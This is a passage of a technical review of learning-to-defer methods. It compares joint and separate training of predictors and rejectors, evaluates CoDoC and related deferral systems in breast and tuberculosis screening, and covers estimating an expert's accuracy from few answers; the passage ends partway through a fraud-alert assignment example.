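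The loss shrinks as the predictor's family grows. Suppose there are 101 almost equally common inputs, and the family contains every yes-or-no rule on them except the one that is right on all 101. Its VC dimension is then 100, and for any 100 of the inputs it contains a predictor that is right on all of them. The expert is right on only one input. Joint training chooses the predictor that is wrong only on that input and defers it to the expert, so the system makes no errors. Separate training chooses the predictor that is wrong only on the input slightly rarer than the rest, where the expert is probably wrong too, so the system has an error rate of about 1 per cent. With 1,001 inputs and again only the perfect rule missing, the VC dimension is 1,000 and the error rate falls to about 0.1 per cent. If the family contains a predictor that gives the best possible answer for every input, the predictor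 with the lowest average error is also the best one on whatever cases remain after deferral.

Charusaie and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a simulated expert who was perfect on five of the ten classes and guessed on the others. The advantage of joint training shrank as they enlarged the predictor and kept the rejector the same size. The theorem doesn't strictly cover this experiment, because the problem has ten classes and the joint training minimised a surrogate.

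### Why joint training can do worse

The theorem compares the best possible results of both procedures, but in practice joint training may not get close to its best. One reason is underfitting. In *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2022) traced this to how the usual joint losses handle a fixed deferral cost. They studied a version of Mozannar and Sontag's loss, which treats "defer" as an extra class. To include a deferral cost $c$ without negative weights, this version gives the true label a weight of $1+c$ and every wrong label a weight of $c$, so training partly rewards wrong answers.

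For an input on which the expert is always wrong, the probabilities that minimise this loss are

$$\hat p(k\mid x)=\frac{\Pr(y=k\mid x)+c}{1+Kc},$$

where $K$ is the number of classes. Suppose the true label is certain and $c=0.1$. With 10 classes, the model should give it a probability of 0.55 and each wrong label 0.05. With 100 classes, the figures are 0.10 and 0.009. The true label still comes first, so the loss is consistent, but the margin is so small that a model trained on limited data easily confuses the labels. In a CIFAR-100 experiment, the predictor's accuracy fell as the deferral cost rose, even on its own training data. Mozannar and Sontag's original loss uses weights that vary between examples and avoids the problem where the expert is right, but not where the expert is wrong.

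Narasimhan and colleagues proposed a form of post-hoc deferral. They trained the model with a deferral cost of zero, then introduced the cost by either adjusting the deferral threshold or training only the rejector. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet with specialist experts, this was more accurate than joint training at most deferral rates, especially low ones. At high deferral costs, the joint methods did much worse than an ordinarily trained predictor that never deferred. But the comparison isn't quite a test of leaving an existing predictor unchanged, because both versions of the post-hoc method used the expert's answers in the first stage of training.

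Joint training has further difficulties when there are several experts. Most joint methods give every class and every expert a score and train all the scores together. In *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates*, Montreuil and colleagues show that this makes the experts interfere with the classifier. In the multi-expert version of Mozannar and Sontag's loss, the size of a training update grows with the number of experts who are right. If six of eight are right, the example counts seven times as much as in ordinary training. Such examples tend to be easy, so training concentrates on them at the expense of cases where the choice between predictor and expert is close.

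Repairs to this loss have caused other problems. One variant rewards only the highest-scoring correct expert and lowers the scores of the other correct experts, so a rare specialist can drop out. Another, the asymmetric softmax, estimates the experts' accuracies correctly at its minimum, but the experts' errors still affect the class scores during training. In a CIFAR-10 test with simulated, largely redundant experts, this variant's classifier accuracy was 83.1 per cent with 8 experts and 68.0 per cent with 32, compared with about 91 per cent for a classifier trained without experts.

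Montreuil and colleagues propose giving the classifier its ordinary loss and estimating each expert's accuracy separately. With 32 experts, the classifier's accuracy then stayed at about 91 per cent, and the whole system reached 91.9. But the updates to the class scores no longer depend on what the experts get right, so this loss doesn't directly train the classifier to specialise where they are weak. Between P1 and P2, this loss would favour P1. The paper's guarantee doesn't rule this out, because it concerns models that can represent any function, and those gain nothing from specialising.

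### The best pair can be hard to find

Even a joint loss without these faults may be impractical to minimise. In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) studied two-class problems where some linear predictor and linear rejector together make no errors. They proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a linear pair that does even slightly better than coin-flipping, unless NP = RP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

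The proof uses an expert who always answers "no". The system then outputs "yes" only if the rejector keeps the case and the predictor outputs "yes", so the "yes" cases are those on the right side of two flat boundaries. Finding two such boundaries was already known to be hard. With a fixed predictor, only the rejector's boundary has to be found. If a perfect linear rejector exists, it has to separate the cases that only the predictor gets right from those that only the expert gets right, and linear programming can find such a rejector efficiently. If none exists, finding the best linear rejector can still be hard.

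This is a worst-case result, and Mozannar and colleagues also give methods that often work. One solves the linear problem exactly with integer programming, but only for moderately sized datasets. In a synthetic test with 1,000 examples, where the best achievable error was 7.5 per cent, its error was 11.2 per cent, compared with 21.4 per cent for the best earlier method. They also designed a surrogate loss whose minimum is a perfect pair whenever the model family contains one, and its error in the same test was 17.8 per cent. They left open whether a loss with this property could also be Bayes-consistent, a question that *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) addresses. Neither property makes the minimum easy to find. For linear pairs, a convex loss that always led to the perfect pair would contradict the hardness theorem.

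### When a fixed predictor costs little

Post-hoc deferral loses little if the predictor is already close to the best possible one. Narasimhan and colleagues proved that the system's excess loss is at most the predictor's excess error rate plus a term that vanishes as the rejector's training approaches its optimum. If no classifier could beat the predictor by more than 1 point, keeping it fixed loses at most 1 point. A classifier that matched P1 on group 1 and P2 on group 2 would be 10 points more accurate than P1, so the bound for P1 is at least 10 points. The actual loss is 7.5 points.

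The loss is also small if even the best joint system would rarely defer. Suppose it defers 3 per cent of cases. At worst, its predictor is wrong on all of them, so using that predictor alone would raise the error rate by at most 3 points. A predictor from the same family trained for average accuracy does at least as well alone, and it can be used without deferring, so separate training loses at most 3 points.

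Separate training also has an advantage when expert answers are scarce. Joint training needs the expert's answer on every example, whereas a separately trained predictor can learn from examples that have only a true label. Charusaie and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 that separate training was more accurate when the expert had answered only a small part of the data, even when the joint method first trained its classifier on all the labels. Their paper also shows how to choose which cases to ask the expert about.

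The table shows system accuracy in per cent for three methods in Mozannar and colleagues' benchmark, which gives an idea of the differences in practice. The first trains predictor and rejector separately and compares the predictor's confidence with an estimate of the expert's. The second thresholds the predictor's confidence alone. The third uses their joint loss, plus a term that keeps the predictor accurate on deferred cases.

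| Task | Separate training | Predictor's confidence only | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, simulated expert perfect on 5 classes | 62.1 | 74.7 | 79.5 |
| CIFAR-10, human labels | 96.8 | 96.6 | 96.9 |
| Hate speech | 92.1 | 92.6 | 92.4 |
| Very noisy photographs | 74.3 | 75.6 | 75.5 |
| Chest X-rays, collapsed lung | 97.8 | 97.2 | 97.6 |
| Chest X-rays, airspace opacity | 90.5 | 89.9 | 91.3 |

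With the simulated expert, joint training beats separate training by 17.4 points, but most of this gap probably comes from the rejector. A threshold on the confidence of an ordinarily trained predictor gives 74.7 per cent, so at most about 5 points come from training the predictor to account for the expert.

On all nine tasks with human experts, including four that the table omits, joint training ranged from 0.7 points worse than separate training to 1.2 points better. The largest gain was on the very noisy photographs, where it amounts to about three of the roughly 240 images in each test set. Most of these tasks used large pretrained networks, while the task with the simulated expert used a small network with three convolutional layers. This fits the theory that flexible predictors lose less from separate training. Mozannar and colleagues recommend trying separate training first.

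A model behind an API may perform worse than the predictors in these tests, because its developer may have trained it on a different population. Even a large model can then have an error rate well above the best achievable. An organisation that can train its own small model can fit it to the cases where the expert is weak. The losses for several experts allow the rejector to choose this model as well. In the example, adding P2 alongside a frozen P1 would restore the full 85 per cent.

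## Deferring to clinicians using only a diagnostic model's score

A hospital that buys a diagnostic model usually has to use it as delivered, partly because regulators may have approved it only in a fixed form. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) built a rejector for this situation, CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, which *Nature Medicine* published in 2023. For a new patient, the rejector's only input is the model's confidence score, which runs from 0 (certainly no disease) to 1 (certainly disease).

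To train the rejector, a hospital needs the model's score, the clinician's opinion and the confirmed diagnosis, for example from a biopsy, for each patient in a set of past cases. The model's yes-or-no answer follows from the score, so this is full feedback. The method needs neither the images nor the model's internals, and Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023) say in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* that the team never had access to its partners' images. The patients should not come from the model's training data, because a model usually does better on that data and a rejector fitted to it would defer too rarely.

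### From scores to deferral ranges

The hospital first sets an operating point $\theta$, the score above which the model's answer counts as "disease". CoDoC maximises a weighted average of sensitivity (the share of diseased patients the system identifies) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears), with weights $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$. Accuracy would be a poor objective in screening because, if 1 woman in 100 has cancer, a system that clears everyone is right 99 per cent of the time.

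Above $\theta$, the model's answer is always "disease", so deferring helps if the clinician clears a healthy patient and does harm if the clinician clears a diseased one. Below $\theta$, deferring helps if the clinician finds a disease the model missed and does harm if the clinician raises a false alarm. Write $p(z,m\mid y)$ for how common score $z$ and opinion $m$ are among patients with true state $y$, where 1 means disease. The advantage of deferring at score $z$ is then

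$$A(z)=\begin{cases}(1-\lambda)\,p(z,0\mid 0)-\lambda\,p(z,0\mid 1) & \text{if } z>\theta,\\[2pt] \lambda\,p(z,1\mid 1)-(1-\lambda)\,p(z,1\mid 0) & \text{if } z\le\theta.\end{cases}$$

The rejector defers wherever $A(z)$ is positive. This rule is optimal when the two kinds of error have different penalties and deferral has none, although a hospital can add a penalty for deferral.

Suppose 10,000 women attend screening and 100 of them have cancer. The table divides all 10,000 into four score ranges. The last two columns give the change, in percentage points, if the system defers everyone in that range to clinicians.

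| Score | Women with cancer | Healthy women | Model's answer | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 2 | 8,000 | no disease | +1 | −2.4 |
| Just below $\theta$ | 8 | 1,500 | no disease | +5 | −1.0 |
| Just above $\theta$ | 20 | 350 | disease | −2 | +3.0 |
| Very high | 70 | 50 | disease | −6 | +0.2 |

Just above $\theta$, for example, the clinician would miss 2 of the 20 cancers but clear 300 of the 350 healthy women. With equal weights, the system should defer the two middle ranges, which contain 19 per cent of the women. Its sensitivity is then 93 per cent and its specificity 98 per cent, compared with 90 and 96 for the model alone and 88 and 96 for the clinician alone. If the hospital raises $\lambda$ to 0.7, the 2 missed cancers outweigh the 300 false alarms avoided, and the system should defer only the range just below $\theta$.

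The four densities are hard to estimate because real scores are continuous and cancers are rare. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues had used a simpler method in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (2022), searching for the two thresholds that worked best on past cases. With few cancers, many pairs of thresholds give identical results on those cases but treat new patients differently. CoDoC uses kernel density estimation, which replaces each observed score with a small bump and adds up the bumps. The points where the smoothed advantage crosses zero become the limits of the deferral ranges. CoDoC chooses the amount of smoothing using a separate set of patients. Dvijotham and colleagues found that the two methods gave nearly the same results on large datasets, but smoothing did better on a dataset with only 26 cancers available for tuning.

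### Breast screening

The largest test used past mammograms from 25,856 women at two English screening centres. Biopsies confirmed cancer in 414 of the women within 39 months. Some of these cancers probably weren't visible at screening, which helps explain the low sensitivities. In England, two readers assess each mammogram. The second can see the first's opinion, and a third may arbitrate. Dvijotham and colleagues fitted the rejector on 12,169 other cases, including 243 cancers, and used 48,586 more to choose between versions of it.

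The approximate counts below follow from the sensitivities and specificities they report.

| Policy | Cancers missed | False alarms | Human reads per woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader alone | 154 | 1,830 | 1 |
| Double reading with arbitration | 134 | 990 | 2.1 |
| Model alone | 145 | 1,550 | 0 |
| CoDoC deferring to one reader, tuned for sensitivity | 113 | 2,090 | 0.34 |
| CoDoC deferring to one reader, tuned for specificity | 147 | 890 | 0.15 |
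| CoDoC deferring to double reading, tuned for specificity | 131 | 790 | 0.7 |

In the strongest result, shown in the last row, CoDoC missed about as many cancers as double reading, raised about 200 fewer false alarms and needed a third as much reading. The abstract reports a 25 per cent reduction in false positives, but the reduction calculated from the reported specificities, 96.1 and 96.9 per cent, is about 20 per cent. When tuned for sensitivity, CoDoC found about 14 more cancers than double reading but raised about 250 more false alarms.

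Dvijotham and colleagues also claim that CoDoC with one reader is more accurate than double reading while using 15 per cent of that reader's time. Their figures don't support this, because at that setting CoDoC raises about 100 fewer false alarms than double reading but misses about 13 more cancers. Under their statistical tests, a policy counts as "non-inferior" in sensitivity if the data rule out a loss of more than 5 percentage points, here about 21 cancers.

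In a second test, on 7,074 examinations at NYU Langone Health in New York, another developer's model had a sensitivity of 86.7 per cent and a specificity of 70.0 per cent, both lower than the radiologists' 96.7 and 84.5 per cent. CoDoC kept the radiologists' sensitivity, raised specificity to 90.9 per cent and sent them slightly under half of the cases. A weak model can therefore still be useful if it is reliable at some scores. However, the test set contained only about 30 cancers, and a case counted as cancer only if a biopsy confirmed it within 120 days. A woman whose cancer the radiologist missed would rarely have a biopsy that soon, so the radiologists' true sensitivity is probably lower than 96.7 per cent.

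In the English data, the model had much lower specificity than the reader for women over 70. CoDoC had no access to the women's ages, but it deferred their cases more often and recovered much of the lost specificity. It still didn't outperform the reader in this group.

### Tuberculosis screening

Dvijotham and colleagues also tested five commercial systems that read chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis. The data came from 23,954 people at three screening centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh, half for training and half for testing. The decision was whether to give a patient an Xpert test, which looks for the bacterium's genes in sputum. Everyone in the study had taken the test, so its result could serve as the ground truth. The table gives sensitivity and specificity in per cent. The radiologists alone had a sensitivity of 89.4 and a specificity of 62.4.

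| Manufacturer | Model alone | With CoDoC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.9 / 65.6 | 90.5 / 68.3 |
| 2 | 89.5 / 62.5 | 89.3 / 64.2 |
| 3 | 89.7 / 62.7 | 89.2 / 67.7 |
| 4 | 91.9 / 67.9 | 90.6 / 70.8 |
| 5 | 92.8 / 69.1 | 91.8 / 71.7 |

For the first three systems, deferral cut false positives by 5 to 15 per cent with little loss of sensitivity, and radiologists read roughly a quarter to a third of the X-rays. Systems 4 and 5, the two most accurate, did not benefit. Their specificity rose, but their sensitivity fell by 1.3 and 1.0 points, and a hospital can make a similar trade without any radiologist by raising the model's operating point.

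To test whether a better rejector could have helped these two systems, Dvijotham and colleagues allowed up to ten separate deferral ranges and fitted them to the test patients. Fitting to test data exaggerates any gain, but performance was still very close to the model's own. More data or a more flexible rule would therefore not have helped as long as the score was the only input. A rejector with access to the X-ray might do better. A hospital can run the same check on its own records before deciding whether to use deferral.

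### Showing the clinician the model's advice

CoDoC assumes that the clinician reads a deferred case without help from the model. Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, added a third option, deferring the case and showing the clinician the model's advice. The rejector can treat the clinician with advice as a second expert, so methods for several experts apply directly. Showing the advice doesn't always help. Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, in *Calibrating Reliance*, report that clinicians often rely on AI second opinions too much or too little.

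Sun and colleagues used Collab-CXR, a public set of 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without AI assistance. For each of 14 conditions, the rejector chose between the AI, the radiologist alone and the radiologist with AI assistance. Different radiologists had read different images, so the researchers pooled their answers to simulate a single expert. The three options were almost equally accurate, at 92.0 per cent for the AI, 91.9 for the radiologist alone and 92.3 for the radiologist with AI assistance.

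They compared four rejectors. Two were built from decision trees (random forest and XGBoost), and two were small neural networks, one trained with cross-entropy and the other with a loss based on that of Mao and colleagues. They trained each rejector on different combinations of inputs to find out which inputs mattered. The table shows the system's accuracy in per cent for some of these combinations, averaged over 20 random splits.

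| Rejector | Condition only | AI output only | Both | Both plus image features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 97.4 | 95.5 | 96.2 | 96.8 |
| XGBoost | 97.0 | 96.4 | 97.2 | 97.0 |
| Network, cross-entropy | 97.5 | 96.8 | 97.5 | 93.1 |
| Network, loss based on Mao and colleagues' | 93.6 | 93.1 | 94.3 | 92.2 |

The best system deferred 38 per cent of decisions. Adding general image features reduced the accuracy of both networks. Features adapted to each condition brought the cross-entropy network back to 96.9 per cent, which was no better than using no image features. With the adapted features, the fourth rejector scored 92.0 per cent, the accuracy it would have if it never deferred to the radiologist and always used the AI's answer. Some runs also used the radiologist's answer as an input, which a real system wouldn't have before deferring, but this hardly changed the best results.

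Without the option of showing advice, the best result was 92.0 per cent, so advice appears to add 5.5 points. That is hard to reconcile with the first column of the table. A rejector whose only input is the condition amounts to a list of 14 choices, one per condition. For advice to add 5.5 points to such a list, radiologists with advice would have to be far better than both alternatives on several conditions. In data that Sun and colleagues simulated to resemble Collab-CXR, the accuracy of the radiologist with advice nearly always lies between the other two. If the same holds in Collab-CXR, advice is rarely the best choice for a condition, and the two-option rejector probably trained badly, which Sun and colleagues suspect was due to overfitting.

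Sun and colleagues repeated the comparison on two larger datasets, CheXpert and VinDr-CXR. Adding the third option raised accuracy from 95.0 to 98.8 per cent on CheXpert and from 95.3 to 96.9 per cent on VinDr-CXR. The radiologists' unaided readings are real, but the researchers simulated both the AI's answers and the effect of advice by randomly changing correct labels, so these results can't show how radiologists respond to advice. They describe their study as the first test of learning to defer on real medical images with human readings, but CoDoC had used radiologists' recorded decisions four years earlier.

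### Moving to another hospital

Dvijotham and Cemgil call the CoDoC research "purely theoretical", because it used historical data and never ran in a clinic. The same score may also mean something different at another hospital. Dvijotham and colleagues applied their first mammography model to a US screening centre that had contributed no training data. CoDoC achieved a sensitivity of 56.9 per cent, compared with the radiologists' 50.0 per cent, at similar specificity and with about half the reading. But they had refitted the rejector on 8,783 local cases, so the result shows that a model can be used at a new hospital if the rejector is retrained there. They also report success with only 40 local cases. At this centre's cancer rate, 40 randomly chosen cases have about an even chance of including no cancers, so a hospital would have to select them deliberately.

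Leibig and colleagues set two thresholds using data from six German screening sites and applied them unchanged at two others, to 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations. Sensitivity was 2.6 percentage points higher than a single radiologist's, and specificity was 1.0 point higher. At the original sites, the gains were 4.0 and 0.5 points. The rule therefore worked at new sites, though they belonged to the same national programme. The test included only cancers found by screening, so it left out any that both original readers missed.

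Thresholds can still need adjustment in live use. According to HospiMedica's *AI Boosts Breast Cancer Detection and Cuts Screening Workload*, an AI reader used at 12 London sites initially recalled more women than its target allowed. Its recall rate remained higher even after the investigators changed the criteria.

### Clinicians' behaviour in live use

Fitting a rejector to past opinions also relies on clinicians judging deferred cases as they did before. They gave those opinions while reading every case, unaware that a system would later select some of the cases. A radiologist who knows a case was deferred may look harder at it or be quicker to recall the patient. Deferral can also make disease much more common among the cases clinicians read.

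Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied a live version of the two-threshold system at 12 German sites, with 461,818 women and 119 radiologists. The AI tagged low-scoring examinations as "normal", but radiologists still read them. If a radiologist cleared a high-scoring examination, the software displayed an alert prompting a second look. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of 2,233 alerts (48 per cent), whereas Leibig and colleagues had assumed in their simulation that radiologists would accept all of them. The accepted alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Only later follow-up will show how many of the rejected alerts were also for examinations of women with cancer.

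The tags also affected how radiologists worked. Some read the "normal" examinations in the AI software and then switched to their usual program for the rest, partly because it had better tools for suspicious cases. This created unplanned differences between the groups with and without AI support, so the researchers had to change their analysis. After adjustment, the AI-supported group had 6.7 detected cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 in the other group, and the recall rates were 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000. Before adjustment, the recall rates were 44.5 and 38.4. The conclusion that AI didn't increase recalls therefore depends on the adjustment, although the researchers obtained similar results with several other methods.

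Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged "normal" and 30 seconds on those without a tag. The researchers couldn't measure reading times without AI, so some of this difference may reflect easier images. They calculated that if nobody had read the "normal" examinations, reading would have fallen by 56.7 per cent and the adjusted detection rate would hardly have changed. However, the AI-supported group would have missed 20 cancers that radiologists found despite the tag.

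In *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*, Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of automation in a prospective trial with 31,301 women in Spain. The AI strategy labelled 19,917 examinations normal without human review and sent the other 11,384 to two radiologists, which reduced reading by 63.6 per cent, according to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*. Every woman also had standard double reading, so the trial could check the automatic decisions without relying on them for anyone's care. Standard reading found 198 cancers, or 6.3 per 1,000 women. If nearly all of these were among the examinations sent to the radiologists, the rate there was about 17 per 1,000, almost three times what the radiologists were used to. The AI strategy found more cancers than standard reading,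 according to AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. Its radiologists also had AI support while reading, so the trial can't separate the benefit of deferral from the benefit of advice.

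## Learning an expert's strengths from few of the expert's answers

Dvijotham and colleagues fitted CoDoC's breast-screening rejector on 12,169 cases for which they had a radiologist's opinion. A hospital that hires a new radiologist has no such record for her. It may still have thousands of old images with confirmed diagnoses, and it can run the predictor on them to see where the predictor errs. To compare her with the predictor, the hospital then lacks only $q(x)=\Pr(m=y\mid x)$, her chance of being right on cases that look like $x$.

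Because the true labels are available, each of the expert's answers can be marked right or wrong, and the optimal rule needs no other information about her. Estimating $q(x)$ is therefore an ordinary binary classification problem with a very small training set.

### A model of the expert's mistakes

Mozannar and Sontag tested learning an expert's strengths from few answers in 2020 on CIFAR10H, which contains about fifty crowdworkers' labels for each of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10. They simulated an average annotator by drawing one of these labels per image. This expert is right on 95.2 per cent of images overall, but on only 91.0 per cent of cats. They trained on half of the 10,000 images with the expert's answers and tested on the other half. They also trained on the 50,000 regular training images, which had true labels only, so the expert had answered 9 per cent of the training data.

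They first trained a model on the 5,000 answered images to predict whether the expert errs. They then used its predictions in place of the expert's missing results on the other 50,000, and trained the predictor and rejector jointly on all the images. Filling in missing data with a model's predictions is called *imputation*.

The table compares this with two alternatives. In the second row, the model first trains on the 50,000 images and then uses the 5,000 real answers to learn when to defer. In the third, a classifier trained on the 50,000 images and a separate model of the expert each produce a confidence score, and the system goes with whichever is higher. All figures are percentages, and the last column is calculated from the other three.

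| Method | System accuracy | Cases kept | Predictor right on kept cases | Expert right on deferred cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imputed answers | 96.3 | 51.7 | 99.2 | 93 |
| Two steps, real answers only | 96.0 | 60.8 | 98.1 | 93 |
| Separate training | 95.1 | 79.5 | 96.1 | 91 |

With imputed answers, the system beats the expert by about 1.1 points while deferring slightly less than half of the images. Imputation accounts for little of this gain, since accuracy is only 0.3 points higher than in the second row and each of the two accuracies varied by more than 0.2 points between random splits. One reason may be that the error model had few mistakes to learn from. An expert who is right 95.2 per cent of the time makes only about 240 mistakes on 5,000 images.

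The third row is the closest to deferral with a fixed predictor, and it does no better than always asking the expert. Fixing the predictor probably isn't the cause, since separate training came within 0.1 points of joint training on human labels for CIFAR-10 in the later benchmark by Mozannar and colleagues.

To use imputation with a fixed predictor, one would train only the rejector on the completed data, for example with the two-stage loss of Mao and colleagues. But there is less reason to impute in this case, because the imputed answers give the rejector no information about the expert beyond what the error model already contains. One could just as well put the error model's estimate of $q(x)$ directly into the optimal rule. Imputation is mainly useful for running existing training methods that require an expert answer for every case.

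### Six answers per class

*Learning to Defer with Limited Expert Predictions* (Hemmer, Thede and colleagues, 2023) reduced the number of real expert answers needed much further, with a three-step method.

1. They train a network on all the true labels and keep its internal features, the *embedding*. Images of the same class end up close together, so a few answers about some of them say something about the rest.
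2. They train a second model on these features to predict whether the expert is right. It learns from the few real answers and also from unanswered images, by semi-supervised learning. In one version, called FixMatch, the model makes a prediction for a slightly altered copy of an unanswered image. If it is confident enough, that prediction becomes the training label for a heavily altered copy.
3. They generate an artificial answer for every unanswered image. If the model predicts that the expert is right, the artificial answer is the true label. Otherwise it is a wrong label drawn at random.

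A deferral method can skip the random draw if it uses only whether the expert was right. The embedding is separate from the predictor, so all three steps also work when the predictor is available only through an API.

On chest X-rays with real radiologists' readings, every deferral method tested beat both the AI and the radiologist with only six answers per class. On average, the methods reached 98.96 per cent of the accuracy they achieved with a complete set of answers. If the complete set gave 90 per cent accuracy, six answers per class would give about 89.1 per cent. That loss of 0.9 percentage points is not small when the whole gain from deferral may be 1 or 2 points.

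For a yes-or-no finding, six answers per class means twelve answers. If a radiologist is right 90 per cent of the time, twelve randomly chosen answers have a 28 per cent chance of containing no mistakes, in which case they provide no information about where she is weak. Twelve answers can therefore be enough only if her mistakes follow structure that the embedding already captures.

The table gives scores out of 100 for how closely the predicted right-or-wrong results matched the actual results of the weaker of two simulated experts on CIFAR-100.

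| Method | 40 answers | 120 answers | 400 answers | 5,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FixMatch without the embedding | 68.8 | 74.9 | 78.6 | 82.7 |
| Embedding with a simple classifier | 74.5 | 81.6 | 84.7 | 89.2 |
| Embedding with FixMatch | 79.7 | 84.1 | 85.5 | 87.0 |

Most of the benefit comes from the embedding, which depends only on true labels. With 120 answers, semi-supervised learning scores 2.5 points higher than a simple classifier (a support vector machine) on the same features. With 5,000 answers, it does worse than the simple classifier, possibly because the model keeps training on its own mistaken predictions.

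### How errors in the imputed answers reach the rejector

Suppose the estimate of the expert's accuracy is $\hat q(x)$ instead of $q(x)$, and the predictor's accuracy $p(x)$ is known exactly. The rejector now defers when $\hat q(x)-p(x)\ge c$. An error in the estimate matters only if it pushes a case across the threshold. Then $c$ lies between the true gap and the estimated gap, so the loss, which is the distance from the true gap to $c$, can't be larger than the distance between the two gaps, $|\hat q(x)-q(x)|$. Averaging over cases gives

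$$\text{excess deferral loss}\ \le\ \mathbb E\,\big|\hat q(x)-q(x)\big|.$$

An estimate that is off by 4 points on average therefore adds at most 0.04 to the loss per case, and usually much less. In the example, types A, B and C are 10, 15 and 10 points from the threshold, so errors smaller than 10 points have no effect.

This bound assumes that the rejector receives the estimated probability. Mozannar and Sontag, and Hemmer and colleagues, instead round it to "right" or "wrong" before training. This rounding can do harm even if the error model is perfect. The expert is right on 90, 90 and 55 per cent of types A, B and C, all above one half, so every imputed answer is "right". If a tenth of the answers are real and the rest imputed, the expert appears to be right on 99, 99 and 95.5 per cent. The gap for type C then appears to be +35.5 points when it is really −5, so the rejector defers C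 before B. At a cost of 0.05 it defers both, for a loss of 0.125 per case instead of 0.115.

The two-stage loss of Mao and colleagues uses the expert's result only as a weight of 0 or 1, so one can replace that weight with $\hat q(x)$. If $\hat q$ is accurate, this gives the same objective, averaged over cases, as the expert's real answers would.

Testing the system requires real expert answers. If the error model fails to capture a weakness of the expert, the imputed test answers will not show it either, and the system will appear to do well on cases it wrongly sends to the expert. Estimating the accuracy of a 90 per cent expert to within about 2 points takes about 225 real answers, many more than Hemmer and colleagues needed for training.

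### Missing answers as hidden variables

*Probabilistic Learning to Defer* (Nguyen, Do and Carneiro, 2025) considers several experts, each of whom has answered only some of the examples. A model of each expert gives the probability of every possible answer. A gating model, which acts as the rejector, gives the probability of choosing the classifier and of choosing each expert.

The models are trained with expectation–maximisation, a standard procedure for data with hidden parts that alternates between two steps. The E-step uses the current models to calculate how likely each missing answer is and which expert probably suits each case. The M-step retrains the models on the real answers and these probabilities.

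The E-step also uses the true label $y$. For a missing answer $t_j$ from expert $j$, the updated probability has the form

$$\text{new probability of } t_j\ \propto\ \Pr(t_j\mid x)\cdot \Pr(y\mid t_j)^{\,w_j},$$

where $w_j$ is the current probability that expert $j$ is the one to choose for the case. This pulls missing answers towards the truth, and the pull is stronger for experts whom the gating model already favours. Suppose the model of an expert gives her a 70 per cent chance of being right, and a right answer makes the true label 19 times as likely as a wrong one does. With $w_j=0.1$, the updated chance is 76 per cent. With $w_j=0.9$, it is 97 per cent. The M-step then trains her model on that figure, so an early preference for an expert can reinforce itself unless her real answers contradict it.

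The method uses far more expert answers than that of Hemmer and colleagues. On CIFAR-100, Nguyen and colleagues removed 30, 50 or 70 per cent of the answers of two simulated experts. Each expert was right on 10 of the 20 broad categories and wrong half the time on the other 10. With 70 per cent of the answers removed, each expert had still labelled about 15,000 of the 50,000 training images. Nguyen and colleagues plotted accuracy against the share of cases the classifier keeps and concluded that their method matches or beats earlier ones, including two built on Hemmer and colleagues' approach. They also used three medical datasets with real annotators, but in one of these the only expert was right 99 per cent of the time, so no system could have improved on her accuracy by more than one percentage point.

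The original version trains the classifier together with the gating model. Nguyen and colleagues note that one can instead train the classifier separately and treat it as an additional expert that doesn't learn. A fixed predictor can be treated the same way, and none of its answers are missing because it can be run on every case.

They also limit each expert's workload. Without limits, the gating model sends most cases to the best expert, and an overloaded expert makes more mistakes. They cite a radiologist who misdiagnosed a patient on a day when he read 162 cases, compared with an average of 50. Between the two steps, they change the probabilities of choosing each expert as little as possible while keeping every expert's average share of cases within set limits. The solution multiplies each expert's probability by a factor that is the same for all cases, then rescales the probabilities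 to sum to 1. An expert above the limit gets a factor below 1, which penalizes choosing that expert.

Nguyen and colleagues prefer this to setting fees by hand or adding a penalty for missing the target. When they wanted the classifier to keep 20 per cent of CIFAR-100 cases, a penalty weight of 1 made it keep none and a weight of 50 made it keep all of them. Searching between the two didn't help. They also reject the common practice of moving the threshold after training, arguing that it requires the scores of all test cases in advance. This objection is weaker. Soen and colleagues suggest choosing the threshold on a validation set, which needs no test cases and gives roughly the intended share as long as the mix of cases stays the same.

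### One analyst per case

In a bank's fraud department, an alert normally goes to one analyst, who decides whether it is fraud, and nobody records what the others would have said. With ten analysts, nine tenths of the possible answers are missing. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for this situation. FiFAR (Financial Fraud Alert Review) is a public dataset for testing such methods. Its fraud analysts are simulated, because a real bank's records couldn't show what each analyst would have decided about every alert.

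The method first uses a single model to estimate the probability that a given analyst errs on a given alert, with the analyst's identity as one of the inputs. Sharing data across analysts helps when one has a short record, because what most analysts find difficult is probably difficult for that analyst too. Missed fraud and false alarms are estimated separately because they have different costs. The method then assigns a whole batch of alerts at once using constraint programming, which finds the lowest-cost assignment within fixed limits, here the number of alerts each analyst can handle.

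Alerts have to be assigned with the whole batch in mind, as the following example shows. Suppose there are 100 simple and 100 complex alerts, two analysts can review 100 alerts each, and all errors are equally serious.

| | Analyst 1 wrong | Analyst 2 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Simple alerts | 5% | 10% |
| Complex alerts | 10% | 40% |

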